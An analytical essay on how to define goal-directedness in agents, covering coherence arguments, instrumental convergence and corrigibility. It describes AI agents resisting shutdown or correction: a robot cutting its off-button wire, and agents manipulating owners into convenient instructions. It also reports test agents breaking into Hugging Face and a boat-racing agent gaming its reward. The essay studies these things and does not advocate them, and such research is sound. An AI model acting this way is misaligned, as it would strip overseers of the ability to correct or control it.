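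Any reward function can explain any policy π, because the planner may ignore the reward and output π. Such explanations are not necessarily too complicated to take seriously, as these three examples with the robot show.

| Planner | Reward function | What this means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | It has no preferences and simply moves |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | It likes moving |
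| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | It dislikes moving and always does what it dislikes |

The second row is the indicator utility with a trivial planner. All three rows are about as simple as an explanation can be. Running the planner from the shortest pair that explains π on that pair's reward function produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any row of the table. Each row is therefore longer than the shortest explanation by at most a constant. The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which such basic operations are short.

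Another explanation is about as simple as the correct one. If a planner p and a reward function R explain a policy, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before passing it to p. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues R with a few mistakes from someone who wants the opposite and gets nearly everything wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is longer than the three in the table, partly because it has to specify exactly how people go wrong. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A perfect chess player makes no mistakes, so the goal of winning plus a full search may be as short as any other explanation. Simplicity then doesn't count against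 the right goal, but it still can't identify it, because explanations with wrong goals are just as short.

Penalizing running time doesn't help much. The first explanation runs as fast as the policy itself. The second needs to run π only once if the planner can read the program for the reward function and recognize the form "1 for doing what π does". Otherwise, the planner has to run π once for each available action to work out the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, since we can use one row of the table in some states and another row in the rest.

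Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which we can't get from observing them. A common one is that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. This fixes the planner and rules out the person who gets everything wrong. It also makes simplicity more useful. If the planner includes a perfect search, "win at chess" is a shorter reward function than the indicator utility, which has to describe the player's moves again. The drawback is that when people make the same mistake repeatedly, we would conclude that they wanted the result.

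Another approach is to look inside the system. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want him to win so that he will like her. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above ½. Another estimates that chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below ½. Both programs call, but they clearly pursue different goals. Looking inside works only if we know what the variables stand for, which is much harder to find out for a brain than for a program with labels.

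### Comparing a goal with everything that achieves it

A proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, avoids some of these problems. It compares the description length of a goal with that of every policy that achieves the goal equally well, rather than comparing two descriptions of one policy.

Let C be a measure of cost that combines program length with time and memory, both while the agent is acting and during any preparation, such as training. Times enter as logarithms, so that searching through 2ⁿ possibilities costs about as much as storing n bits. A policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, according to those beliefs, satisfies

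C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

where D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. In other words, doing this well costs at least g more than stating the goal and the beliefs.

Since π does as well as itself, g is at most C(π) − C(U) − D. "Always move" is very simple, so it has a low g whatever goal we attribute to it. The indicator utility is about as complex as the policy it contains, so g is about zero. A huge table of random actions is complex, but it presumably achieves no simple goal better than some simple policy does. Reversing the goal doesn't give a high g either, because a policy that is good at achieving U is bad at achieving −U, and many simple policies are equally bad.

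In chess, by contrast, if each doubling of running time counts as one bit, the running time of a program that examines 10⁴⁰ positions one by one adds about 133 bits. Checking whether a position is a win takes almost no time. If no program with a much lower total of bits plays equally well, perfect play has a g of roughly 133 bits.

Someone in the discussion of this proposal objected that we can always build a reward function from a policy with little added complexity, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true only of the reward function contrived in this way. Another reward function may be far simpler than the policy, and the definition requires only that one such function exist.

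Kosoy later found that a version using description length alone also works. This only appears to conflict with the inequality K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(optimizer) + a constant. The standard prior, called the Solomonoff prior, is uncomputable, so there may be no program that acts optimally on it, even though holding it as one's beliefs adds nothing to D.

The definition measures how difficult a goal is to achieve, so a thermostat scores low even if keeping a room warm is a goal. It is also unclear how well the definition identifies a policy's goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions both give a policy a high enough g, acting optimally for one would also be nearly optimal for the other. This would have answered Armstrong and Mindermann, but Kosoy came to think that the conjecture was false as stated and that a different version might be true.

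### Restricting what a goal can be about

MacDermott and colleagues deal with the indicator utility by choosing in advance which variables a utility function may depend on and leaving out the agent's own actions. They don't penalize complicated utility functions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how well assuming that an agent is pursuing U predicts its behavior.

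To turn U into predictions, we take each level of expected utility that some policy could reach and find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of models, from an agent that acts at random to one that acts optimally, without assuming anything else about how it chooses. MEG uses whichever model π′ predicts the actual policy π best and compares it with random guessing:

MEG = the maximum over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

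Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average when the agent follows π. For a single decision, each model assigns an action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β measures how competent the agent is.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model assigns an 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because β may be negative. The researchers point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

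Suppose the robot starts in each room half of the time and moves once. If the utility depends only on the next room and is higher for B, any model that predicts that the robot leaves A with probability p must predict that it leaves B with probability 1 − p. The robot always leaves the room it starts in, so the best choice of p is ½, which is no better than guessing, and MEG is 0. If the utility may also depend on the current room, it can be higher when the robot changes rooms, and MEG rises to 0.69.

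Any deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score if the utility may depend on the agent's actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. Conversely, an agent that has a goal may get a low score if we leave out the variable it cares about.

We may not need to include the distant future, though. They prove that if an agent's actions affect a later variable only through an intermediate one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the later one. Suppose a night watchman can affect whether burglars strike next week only by changing which lights are on tomorrow. Then the watchman's score for the lights is at least as high as the score for the burglaries.

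The experiments use a grid of four rows and ten columns with a cliff along the top. An agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal square in the top right, −10 for the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Wind sometimes blows it upwards. The researchers measured MEG for the true reward, then used a neural network to search for the utility function over states that gave the highest MEG.

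Both scores fell when the agent acted at random more often. With a randomness setting of 0.1, the agent scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the utility function that the search found. At 0.5, these scores were 0.2 and 2.9. An optimal agent scores 37.8 for the true reward, so that score is very sensitive to mistakes. Presumably this is because a slip beside the cliff is so damaging that any model of a competent agent assigns it an extremely low probability.

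They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal to cover up to four squares along the top row and the right-hand column. The agent acted optimally each time.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the utility function found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell, because more policies do well at an easier task and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The other score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. A high score can therefore show that behaviour serves some goal over the chosen variables while picking out a narrower goal than the one the researchers optimized for. (The search may also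 miss the best utility function, which probably explains why its score is the lower of the two in the first row.)

### Choosing a frame

Each of these tests requires the observer to choose something, such as a class of devices, a planner, a penalty for computation or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They use a definition on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment by the observer, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

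We could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as wanting the room to be at 20°, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these descriptions as meaningless, we need an additional principle, such as Occam's razor or maximum entropy. On this view, such principles are therefore part of the frame and can't tell us which frame to use.

The condition about adapting to observations is just as flexible, because whether our robot meets it depends on how we describe its actions. If we call its action "move", the robot does the same thing whatever it observes, but if we call its actions "go to A" and "go to B", it chooses between them according to which room it is in.

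The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues say it still needs exact definitions and a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying we have to choose one. Yet they suggest that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Some verdicts also seem to depend much less on the frame than others. Small changes to the lists of goals and rules are enough to switch the two-room robot between agent and device, whereas a rule for perfect chess that doesn't mention winning would probably have to be enormous.

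### Simple goals or simple policies

If we know a system's whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, we can predict everything it will do. In practice we see only some of its behaviour, and a goal and a rule that both fit what we have seen may lead to different predictions. Suppose we have watched the robot go back and forth between A and B through one door. "It always pushes at that door" and "it tries to change rooms" fit equally well. If the door jams and we open another, the first predicts that the robot will keep pushing at the jammed door, and the second predicts that it will use the new one.

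In a forum discussion about whether utility functions are a good way to think about agents, one participant conceded that a utility function over whole histories can justify any behaviour, but argued that assuming simple beliefs and a simple utility function leads to very different predictions from assuming a simple policy. For example, when people face an unusual situation and have time to think, simple goals and a simple model of the world should predict their behaviour better than simple habits would. The participant's evidence was that people explain each other's behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits and norms, which they probably wouldn't do if habits and norms alone predicted it well enough.

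(This argument also needs some limit on computation. If a policy counts as simple whenever a short program produces it, then every simple goal with a short optimizer already yields a simple policy, and the two assumptions differ by only a constant number of bits.)

The other participant agreed that simple goals generalize better than simple policies, but denied that this supports utility theory over our ordinary ideas about goals and beliefs. Many people have goals, such as never lying, that are easy to state in ordinary language but very complicated as utility functions. The first participant replied that such rules are about policy, because they label actions as good or bad. On this view, simple policies best describe many realistic agents, but simple utility functions also explain behaviour often enough to be worth considering.

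So the first participant interpreted utility theory as the empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain the behaviour of capable agents. The participant asked what the argument for this claim was, and doubted that the usual coherence arguments provide one. Perhaps someone could build an assumption of simplicity into those arguments, but the participant wasn't sure this would work.

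## What leads agents to care about outcomes, and what follows if they do?

In 2026, Yudkowsky commented under Shah's essay that it seemed to miss how the coherence argument works. He imagined someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the better fruit. A trader can earn three cents by trading this person around the circle, back to the fruit they started with. Shah's construction lets us reply that the person may want the history in which they make all three trades. Yudkowsky thinks training would remove such a preference. If a learning environment grades an agent by later outcomes, strategies that go in circles get worse grades, and natural selection works against them in animals in the same way. He thinks this is why most organisms behave as if they ranked their desires.

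Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. First, something has to make the agent care about outcomes. Only then can we conclude that a very capable agent will pursue subgoals that help with almost any outcome, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, a tendency usually called instrumental convergence. Capability alone isn't enough, because an agent that wants to avoid all planning and act at random can satisfy that desire perfectly without gaining anything.

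The commenter accepts Yudkowsky's point about training as a valid argument that AI systems will care about outcomes. Developers already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a system based on a checked result, such as whether a program passes its tests. But the argument is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce. A coherence theorem starts from an agent's preferences and can't be used to show what those preferences are about. A third participant objected that people use "coherence arguments" for a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, so Shah's title was misleading.

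Shah had made a similar point by asking what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds in a deterministic world. With ten outcomes, an agent can face 45 pairwise choices. If those choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes describes them all. But the theorem doesn't determine which outcome ranks first, and the danger from an AI system depends mostly on that. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further, arguing that none of the theorems people usually cite even states that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention such strategies.

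### What training removes

Suppose the two-room robot starts in A, and we train it by giving it a reward of 1 if it is in B after nine cycles. A robot that always moves will be in B after nine moves, so it gets the same reward as a robot that moves once and stays, and training favours neither. If each move also reduces the reward by 0.01, the first robot gets 0.91 and the second gets 0.99, so training favours the second. Rewarding outcomes therefore removes circular behaviour only if going in circles lowers the reward, as losing pennies does in the fruit example.

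When rewards accumulate along the way, the best history can even be a circular one. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program that earned points for hitting targets learned to keep circling and hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race.

Also, training changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent sometimes tries the alternative. Someone in a related discussion imagined rewarding MuZero, a program that learned to play chess very well, for sending its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns. The program would avoid the moves that lead there, so it might never receive the reward, and then its policy wouldn't change. Similarly, a habit that slightly reduces an agent's reward could persist if the agent never tries acting without it.

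Training depends only on what an agent does, so it can't distinguish between two utilities that produce the same behaviour. For example, the indicator utility of the best policy fits a successful agent as well as the developer's intended reward does. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing if we assume that training tends to produce agents with fairly simple preferences that guide them in situations training didn't cover.

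The commenter who divided the argument into two parts illustrated the gap between them with a pretend stock market in a school. The students want the prices to be funny numbers, like 69 or 666, and don't care how much pretend money they end up with. They therefore leave obvious opportunities for profit, although a standard coherence argument would imply that traders shouldn't. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money and anyone who traded for profit would dominate the market, and that markets therefore push behaviour towards coherence even if nobody in them wants it.

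This reply depends on the rules of the market, under which people who trade profitably gain money and people with money gain influence. If competition between AI systems works the same way, it may favour systems that care about future resources. The first commenter strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. Competition between developers, carelessness, or current methods of building AI could each cause this. But the commenter sees no proof that it must happen, and thinks this leaves an important opportunity to make such systems safe.

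### Pressure from within

An agent may also have reasons of its own to become more coherent. Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks we can still learn something from coherence about how agents will behave. A consideration can make some behaviour less likely without ruling it out. An agent whose behaviour looks coherent may also have conflicting preferences that will eventually change what it does.

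In one of her examples, two couples are sitting in separate parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive off. The cars are doing the same thing, but we would expect only the second to leave once its passengers settle their argument.

Another example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and save money, but weighs these aims differently in each choice, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could explain its choices by saying that it likes agreeing to things.

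Grace thinks coherence could spread in three ways: agents may revise their own preferences, their makers may revise them, or coherent agents may outcompete others. She expects revised agents to want roughly what they wanted before. If an agent is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15, it is likely to settle on a fixed exchange rate, such as 12 blue balls for one red, and much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will also waste less effort, like a company that stops hiring chief executives who each reverse the last one's decisions. Grace concludes that growing coherence usually makes an agent more goal-directed in the intuitive sense, and rarely turns it into a robot that just twitches.

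The choice of states matters here too. An agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is coherent if the state includes the day of the week, so it has no reason of its own to change, though its owner may still have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then pays $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted $2.

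AI Impacts lists conditions under which an agent would correct its own incoherence. The agent must be able to detect the problem, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, and it must be able to change its preferences. It must also treat a loss as a reason to change, which isn't guaranteed. The person who paid three cents to trade fruit in a circle liked every trade, and might conclude that losing three cents was fine.

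Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still make choices between lotteries that violate independence, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. (She adds that computers have quickly done other things that took evolution that long, so this is only weak evidence about AI.)

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah replied that her argument starts by assuming that an agent cares about things, which is the step he had questioned. He thinks the argument works if the agent does care about things and they are fairly simple, but that we can't infer from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. He doubted it would be accurate to say that GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) or a very capable expert system (a program that applies rules written by specialists) cares about things.

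Grace then distinguished weak goals, where outcomes sometimes influence an agent's decisions, from strong goals, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones. They also agreed that this pressure probably vanishes for systems without goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is for systems with weak goals.

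Richard Ngo objected to an assumption that Grace and Shah shared. He argued that Grace's argument is about an agent's internal preferences, but she relies on how the agent tends to act to decide what counts as a preference, which leaves her argument open to Shah's original criticism. Ngo compares utility to health points in a computer game. We could prove theorems about characters who die when their points run out, and people also die when they suffer enough damage. But we don't know what a person's health points would be, and a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers.

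Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a theorem showing how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be very valuable, even if it didn't define damage. Ngo accepted this and compared it to the way economists use utility. He worries about using utility to understand or design the inside of an AI system, where concepts, instincts and desires may matter more. Adam Shimi suggested limiting the utility functions we consider by making assumptions about how the agent thinks, for instance by grouping states to reflect those assumptions. That would partition histories by the agent's psychology, whereas Broome partitions them by what could justify a preference.

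### Preferences in language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences over outcomes in language models. They described pairs of outcomes to a model, asked which it preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and a single utility function predicted their answers better.

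They also tested whether the models valued some states as means to others. They described short processes that lead from one state to another with given probabilities, for example from working hard to getting promoted. If a model values hard work as a means, the value it gives hard work should fit the values of the states likely to follow. The fit was better in larger models.

This is evidence that a utility over described states can summarize a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do. A model that learned from human writing could rate both hard work and promotion highly because people do, without ever choosing an action to bring about a later state. Forcing the model to choose between two outcomes can also hide indifference.

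In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan, and used smaller subtasks to work out what each model was capable of. A fully goal-directed model would do as well on the whole task as its abilities allow. Most of the models didn't, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. The test measures how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it, so a low score doesn't show that the model has a different goal or no goal.

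Yudkowsky's evidence is a July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the attack succeeded because training had given the agents preferences coherent enough to support a long plan.

If he is right, the agents took some actions for the sake of later results. But we can't tell from the attack alone which results they valued, or whether they also cared about how they got them. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 post, predicts that superintelligent AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, unless someone invents techniques to prevent it. An imagined optimist in the post replies that humans and today's language models mostly aren't like that. The prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, so neither the 2025 experiments nor the attack can settle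 it.

### Why random utilities over states favour survival

Suppose an agent cares about outcomes, but we have no idea which ones. It first chooses whether to shut down or continue. If it continues, two more choices with two options each take it to one of four rooms. There are then five possible final states: off, or in one of the rooms.

We draw a utility for each final state at random, independently and from the same continuous range, and the agent acts to reach the state with the highest utility. Each of the five states is equally likely to be the best. Four of them require the agent to continue rather than shut down, so it continues with probability 4/5. If continuing instead leads to ten successive two-way choices, each doubling the number of final states the agent can reach, the probability rises to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. The agent avoids shutdown because most of the states it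 might prefer require continuing, even though it has no desire for survival itself.

The probability changes if the utility depends on the history of observations and actions. Suppose an agent that shuts down still chooses two more actions, although they have no effect. There are then four histories in which it shuts down and four in which it continues. The best of the eight is equally likely to be in either group, so the agent continues with probability 1/2.

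| What the utility depends on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after continuing | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Observations and actions, including actions without effect | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Observations and actions, where the history ends at shutdown | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

The last two rows show that allowing the utility to depend on actions isn't enough to remove the bias. The agent must also be able to care which ineffective actions it takes after it has shut down. Few people would count these as different outcomes, and Broome's rule would presumably merge them.

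Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved much more general results of this kind. Their method doesn't assume that utilities are drawn at random. We take any utility function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states. If exactly one of the five final states has the highest utility, 96 of the 120 arrangements put that value on one of the rooms, so 4/5 of them favour continuing. If we assign utilities to the eight histories instead, we can pair each history that continues with one that shuts down and has the same later actions. Swapping the values within every pair turns a utility function that favours continuing into one that favours shutting down, and vice versa, so equally many arrangements favour each.

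Defining utility over histories instead of states can also make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown. Suppose that the four routes after continuing lead to only two rooms. A random utility over final states then favours continuing with probability 2/3, because two of the three final states follow from continuing. If each route produces different observations, the probability rises to 4/5 for a random utility over observation histories. In general, finer partitions favour survival when they split the histories in which the agent continues more than those in which it doesn't. This may explain why one commenter cites Turner as finding that preferences over trajectories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states, while others expect less.

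The probability that the agent continues rather than turning off also depends on how patient it is. Suppose it has a random state reward instead of a final-state utility, and passes through a corridor before it reaches the rooms. If it cares only about the next state, it compares being off with being in the corridor, so it continues with probability 1/2. If it stays in its final state for a very long time and hardly discounts the future, the rewards at the end outweigh everything else and the probability is close to 4/5. For a patient agent, a state-action reward gives the same result. If two actions that have no effect are available in every final state, there are two state-action pairs for being off and eight for the rooms, so the probability is 8/10.

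### From staying on to gaining power

A real agent's utilities aren't independent draws, and training may make some much more likely than others. *Instrumental Convergence?* grants for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. It then asks whether instrumental convergence is strong enough, even so, to make an existential catastrophe the default outcome. (An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.)

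According to one proposition in that discussion, an agent with randomly chosen desires is as likely to choose one complete sequence of actions as another. A commenter accepted this but thought it addressed the wrong question. Suppose one plan is to make a million small changes to the world, and another is to improve one's technology first and then make 999,999 larger changes. The two plans may be equally likely to be best, but if most of the best plans begin by improving technology, the agent will probably start that way. Similarly, in our example, shutting down and going to any particular room each have probability 1/5, but continuing has probability 4/5 because it is the first step of four plans.

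Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether several such results, including Turner's, support the much stronger argument that AI systems with a wide variety of goals will seek power, disempower humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. The four-room example falls far short of supporting it, because the agent keeps its options open but has nobody to disempower. We would also have to know that gaining control over people helps with most of the outcomes the agent might want, that it could succeed, and that the benefits would outweigh the downsides. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) also depends heavily on its assumptions. According to one reader's summary, the key assumption is that extra resources let the agent carry out a strategy with strictly higher utility.

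The agent also needs to know that these options exist. A commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that chess programs became superhuman without ever trying to close other programs on the same computer to get more processing power. Their utility depends only on the final position, but they consider only moves on the board. Similarly, Google Maps finds routes to a destination without trying to protect itself. Another participant replied that these programs work within a model people gave them, whereas an agent that builds its own detailed model of the world would discover that resources are useful.

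Another commenter described how a chess program might shut down its competitors anyway. Suppose it learns to explore many lines of play at once, which uses up the computer's memory, so the operating system closes other programs to free some. The chess program can then explore more positions and play better, so training reinforces the habit. It has gained resources without caring about them or even representing the programs it displaced. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that an agent with no preferences about the world may still behave harmfully.

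Fernandez expects most systems that are easiest to predict by treating them as expected utility maximizers to share subgoals such as gaining computing power and avoiding being switched off. Even the twitching robot's utility might give an agent these subgoals if we described it differently. For example, an agent might want the world to match an extremely specific description that happens to fit what the robot's twitches would cause. To make sure of a match, it would want to predict the effects of its actions and stay switched on. The indicator utility, by contrast, rewards the correct twitch whatever happens next.

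Shah replied that this definition of goal-directedness can't by itself support an argument for danger. Many people find it easiest to predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops have goals, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over. A commenter defended the definition, saying that it is also meant to explain why a mouse seems to have goals, so it shouldn't imply that mice are dangerous. The commenter thought that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it describes a more powerful optimizer.

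### Accepting correction

An agent that cares only about outcomes will usually have a reason to resist its owner's attempts to stop or change it, if most outcomes are easier to achieve while it is switched on. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and doesn't try to manipulate them. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other kinds of preference. An agent with preferences over future states compares courses of action by the state of the world after they are over, typically long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way.

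Byrnes compares two goals an AI system could have. "Humans will ultimately be in control" is a preference over future states. The system could satisfy it by taking control from people and giving it back later, and might do so if that made the final result more certain. "Humans will remain in control" rules this out, but it is not purely about a future state. Byrnes suspects that corrigibility is incompatible with caring only about future states, because whether we can switch off an AI system whenever we want depends on the whole course of events.

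Turner reaches a related conclusion in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, where VNM stands for von Neumann–Morgenstern. He calls an agent weakly corrigible to a policy change if at least one of its optimal policies lets people make the change, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. In the MDP he studies, no state reward makes an agent strictly corrigible to every policy change, and only a reward that is the same in all states makes it weakly corrigible to every change.

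Suppose a robot starts in a hallway and will end up in room A or room B. Its owner can press a button that sends it to whichever room she chooses, but the robot can cut the button's wire first. The robot's utility depends only on its final room. If one room has higher utility, cutting the wire and going there is better than being sent to the other. The robot can therefore accept both instructions only if the rooms have equal utility. Even then, cutting the wire is as good as leaving it alone, because the robot can still go wherever its owner might have sent it, so it is never strictly corrigible.

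One commenter thought the title understated this result. Turner replied that he had proved it for only one MDP and considered the reward at a single time step, so a more general theorem might or might not hold.

Once the state includes the wire, a large reward for ending with the wire intact may make the robot strictly prefer not to cut it. But such a reward still leaves the robot other ways to avoid correction.

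| What earns the reward | How the robot could still avoid correction |
|---|---|
| An intact wire at the end | Cut the wire, go to B, then repair it |
| An intact wire in every cycle | Leave the wire alone and keep the owner away from the button |
| Obeying every instruction | Persuade the owner to give only convenient instructions |

The state reward in the second row adds up over time, so it can prevent a temporary takeover that a final-state utility would allow. The third row requires the state to record which instructions the owner gave and whether the robot obeyed. To prevent manipulation as well, the record would have to show how the owner came to give each instruction, which is much harder to define than whether a wire is intact.

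Shutdown raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* wrote that a corrigible agent must shut down when asked, but must not manipulate people into asking or use the button to bring about side effects it wants. Suppose the agent's utility is u₁ if someone presses the button and it shuts down, and u₂ if nobody presses it. The agent has a reason to get someone to press the button if u₁ is higher, and to stop them if u₂ is higher. If the two are equal, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

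Others questioned Byrnes's distinction itself. A customer who keeps exchanging one pizza for another, just to make the shop's employee run around, may seem to care about what happens along the way, but the employee running around while the customer laughs is also a future state. Byrnes answered that he meant the state after the course of action is finished. The distinction therefore depends on when we say an action ends, just as a final-state utility depends on when a process ends.

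Another objection was that preferences over trajectories are still preferences over consequences in the physical world, so they could also lead an agent to seek power. An agent that wants people to remain in control at every moment might seize resources to protect those people from someone else. Byrnes's distinction shows that some preferences over histories favour accepting correction, but most don't. In the example with the rooms, only half of the random utilities over action-observation histories favour shutting down, and they do so whether or not anyone has asked the agent to shut down.

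Defining an AI system's utility over histories isn't new either. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility had done so. One assigned a score to a first action, an observation and a second action together, which make up a complete history of its three-step scenario. Byrnes conceded that he should have read another of the papers, which defined rewards on histories. But he maintained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had long worked on the problem, expected powerful AI systems to care purely about long-term consequences. If so, the disagreement is about whether training is likely to produce preferences over histories, rather than whether utility can be defined over them.

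In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes combining five utilities, which reward deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain in a less important utility can make up for a loss in a more important one, and proves that an agent with these utilities is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game. In this version, a person decides whether to switch off an agent that may know things the person doesn't. This doesn't contradict Turner's result, since a utility that rewards deference depends on more than the state the agent would otherwise want to reach. The proof assumes the agent has these utilities, so developers would still need a way to give them to an AI system.

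A different approach is to drop the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of histories, and to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In the example with four rooms, shutting down produces a shorter trajectory than continuing, so the agent can prefer one room to another but has no preference between any room and being off. With some further conditions, it will ignore the probabilities of different lengths when maximizing expected utility. Suppose it could stop its owner from pressing the off button, at a loss of 0.1. It wouldn't do so, because this would leave it worse off at every length and otherwise change only the probability of each length.

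Such an agent violates completeness, so no single utility over histories represents its preferences. It might also be open to exploitation. If it prefers A⁺ to A but has no preference between either of them and B, it might swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it had. It can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse A after giving up A⁺, but could still accept A if it had started with B and had not turned down A⁺. The rule works only if the agent remembers which options it turned down, so its policy has to depend on more than what it currently has.
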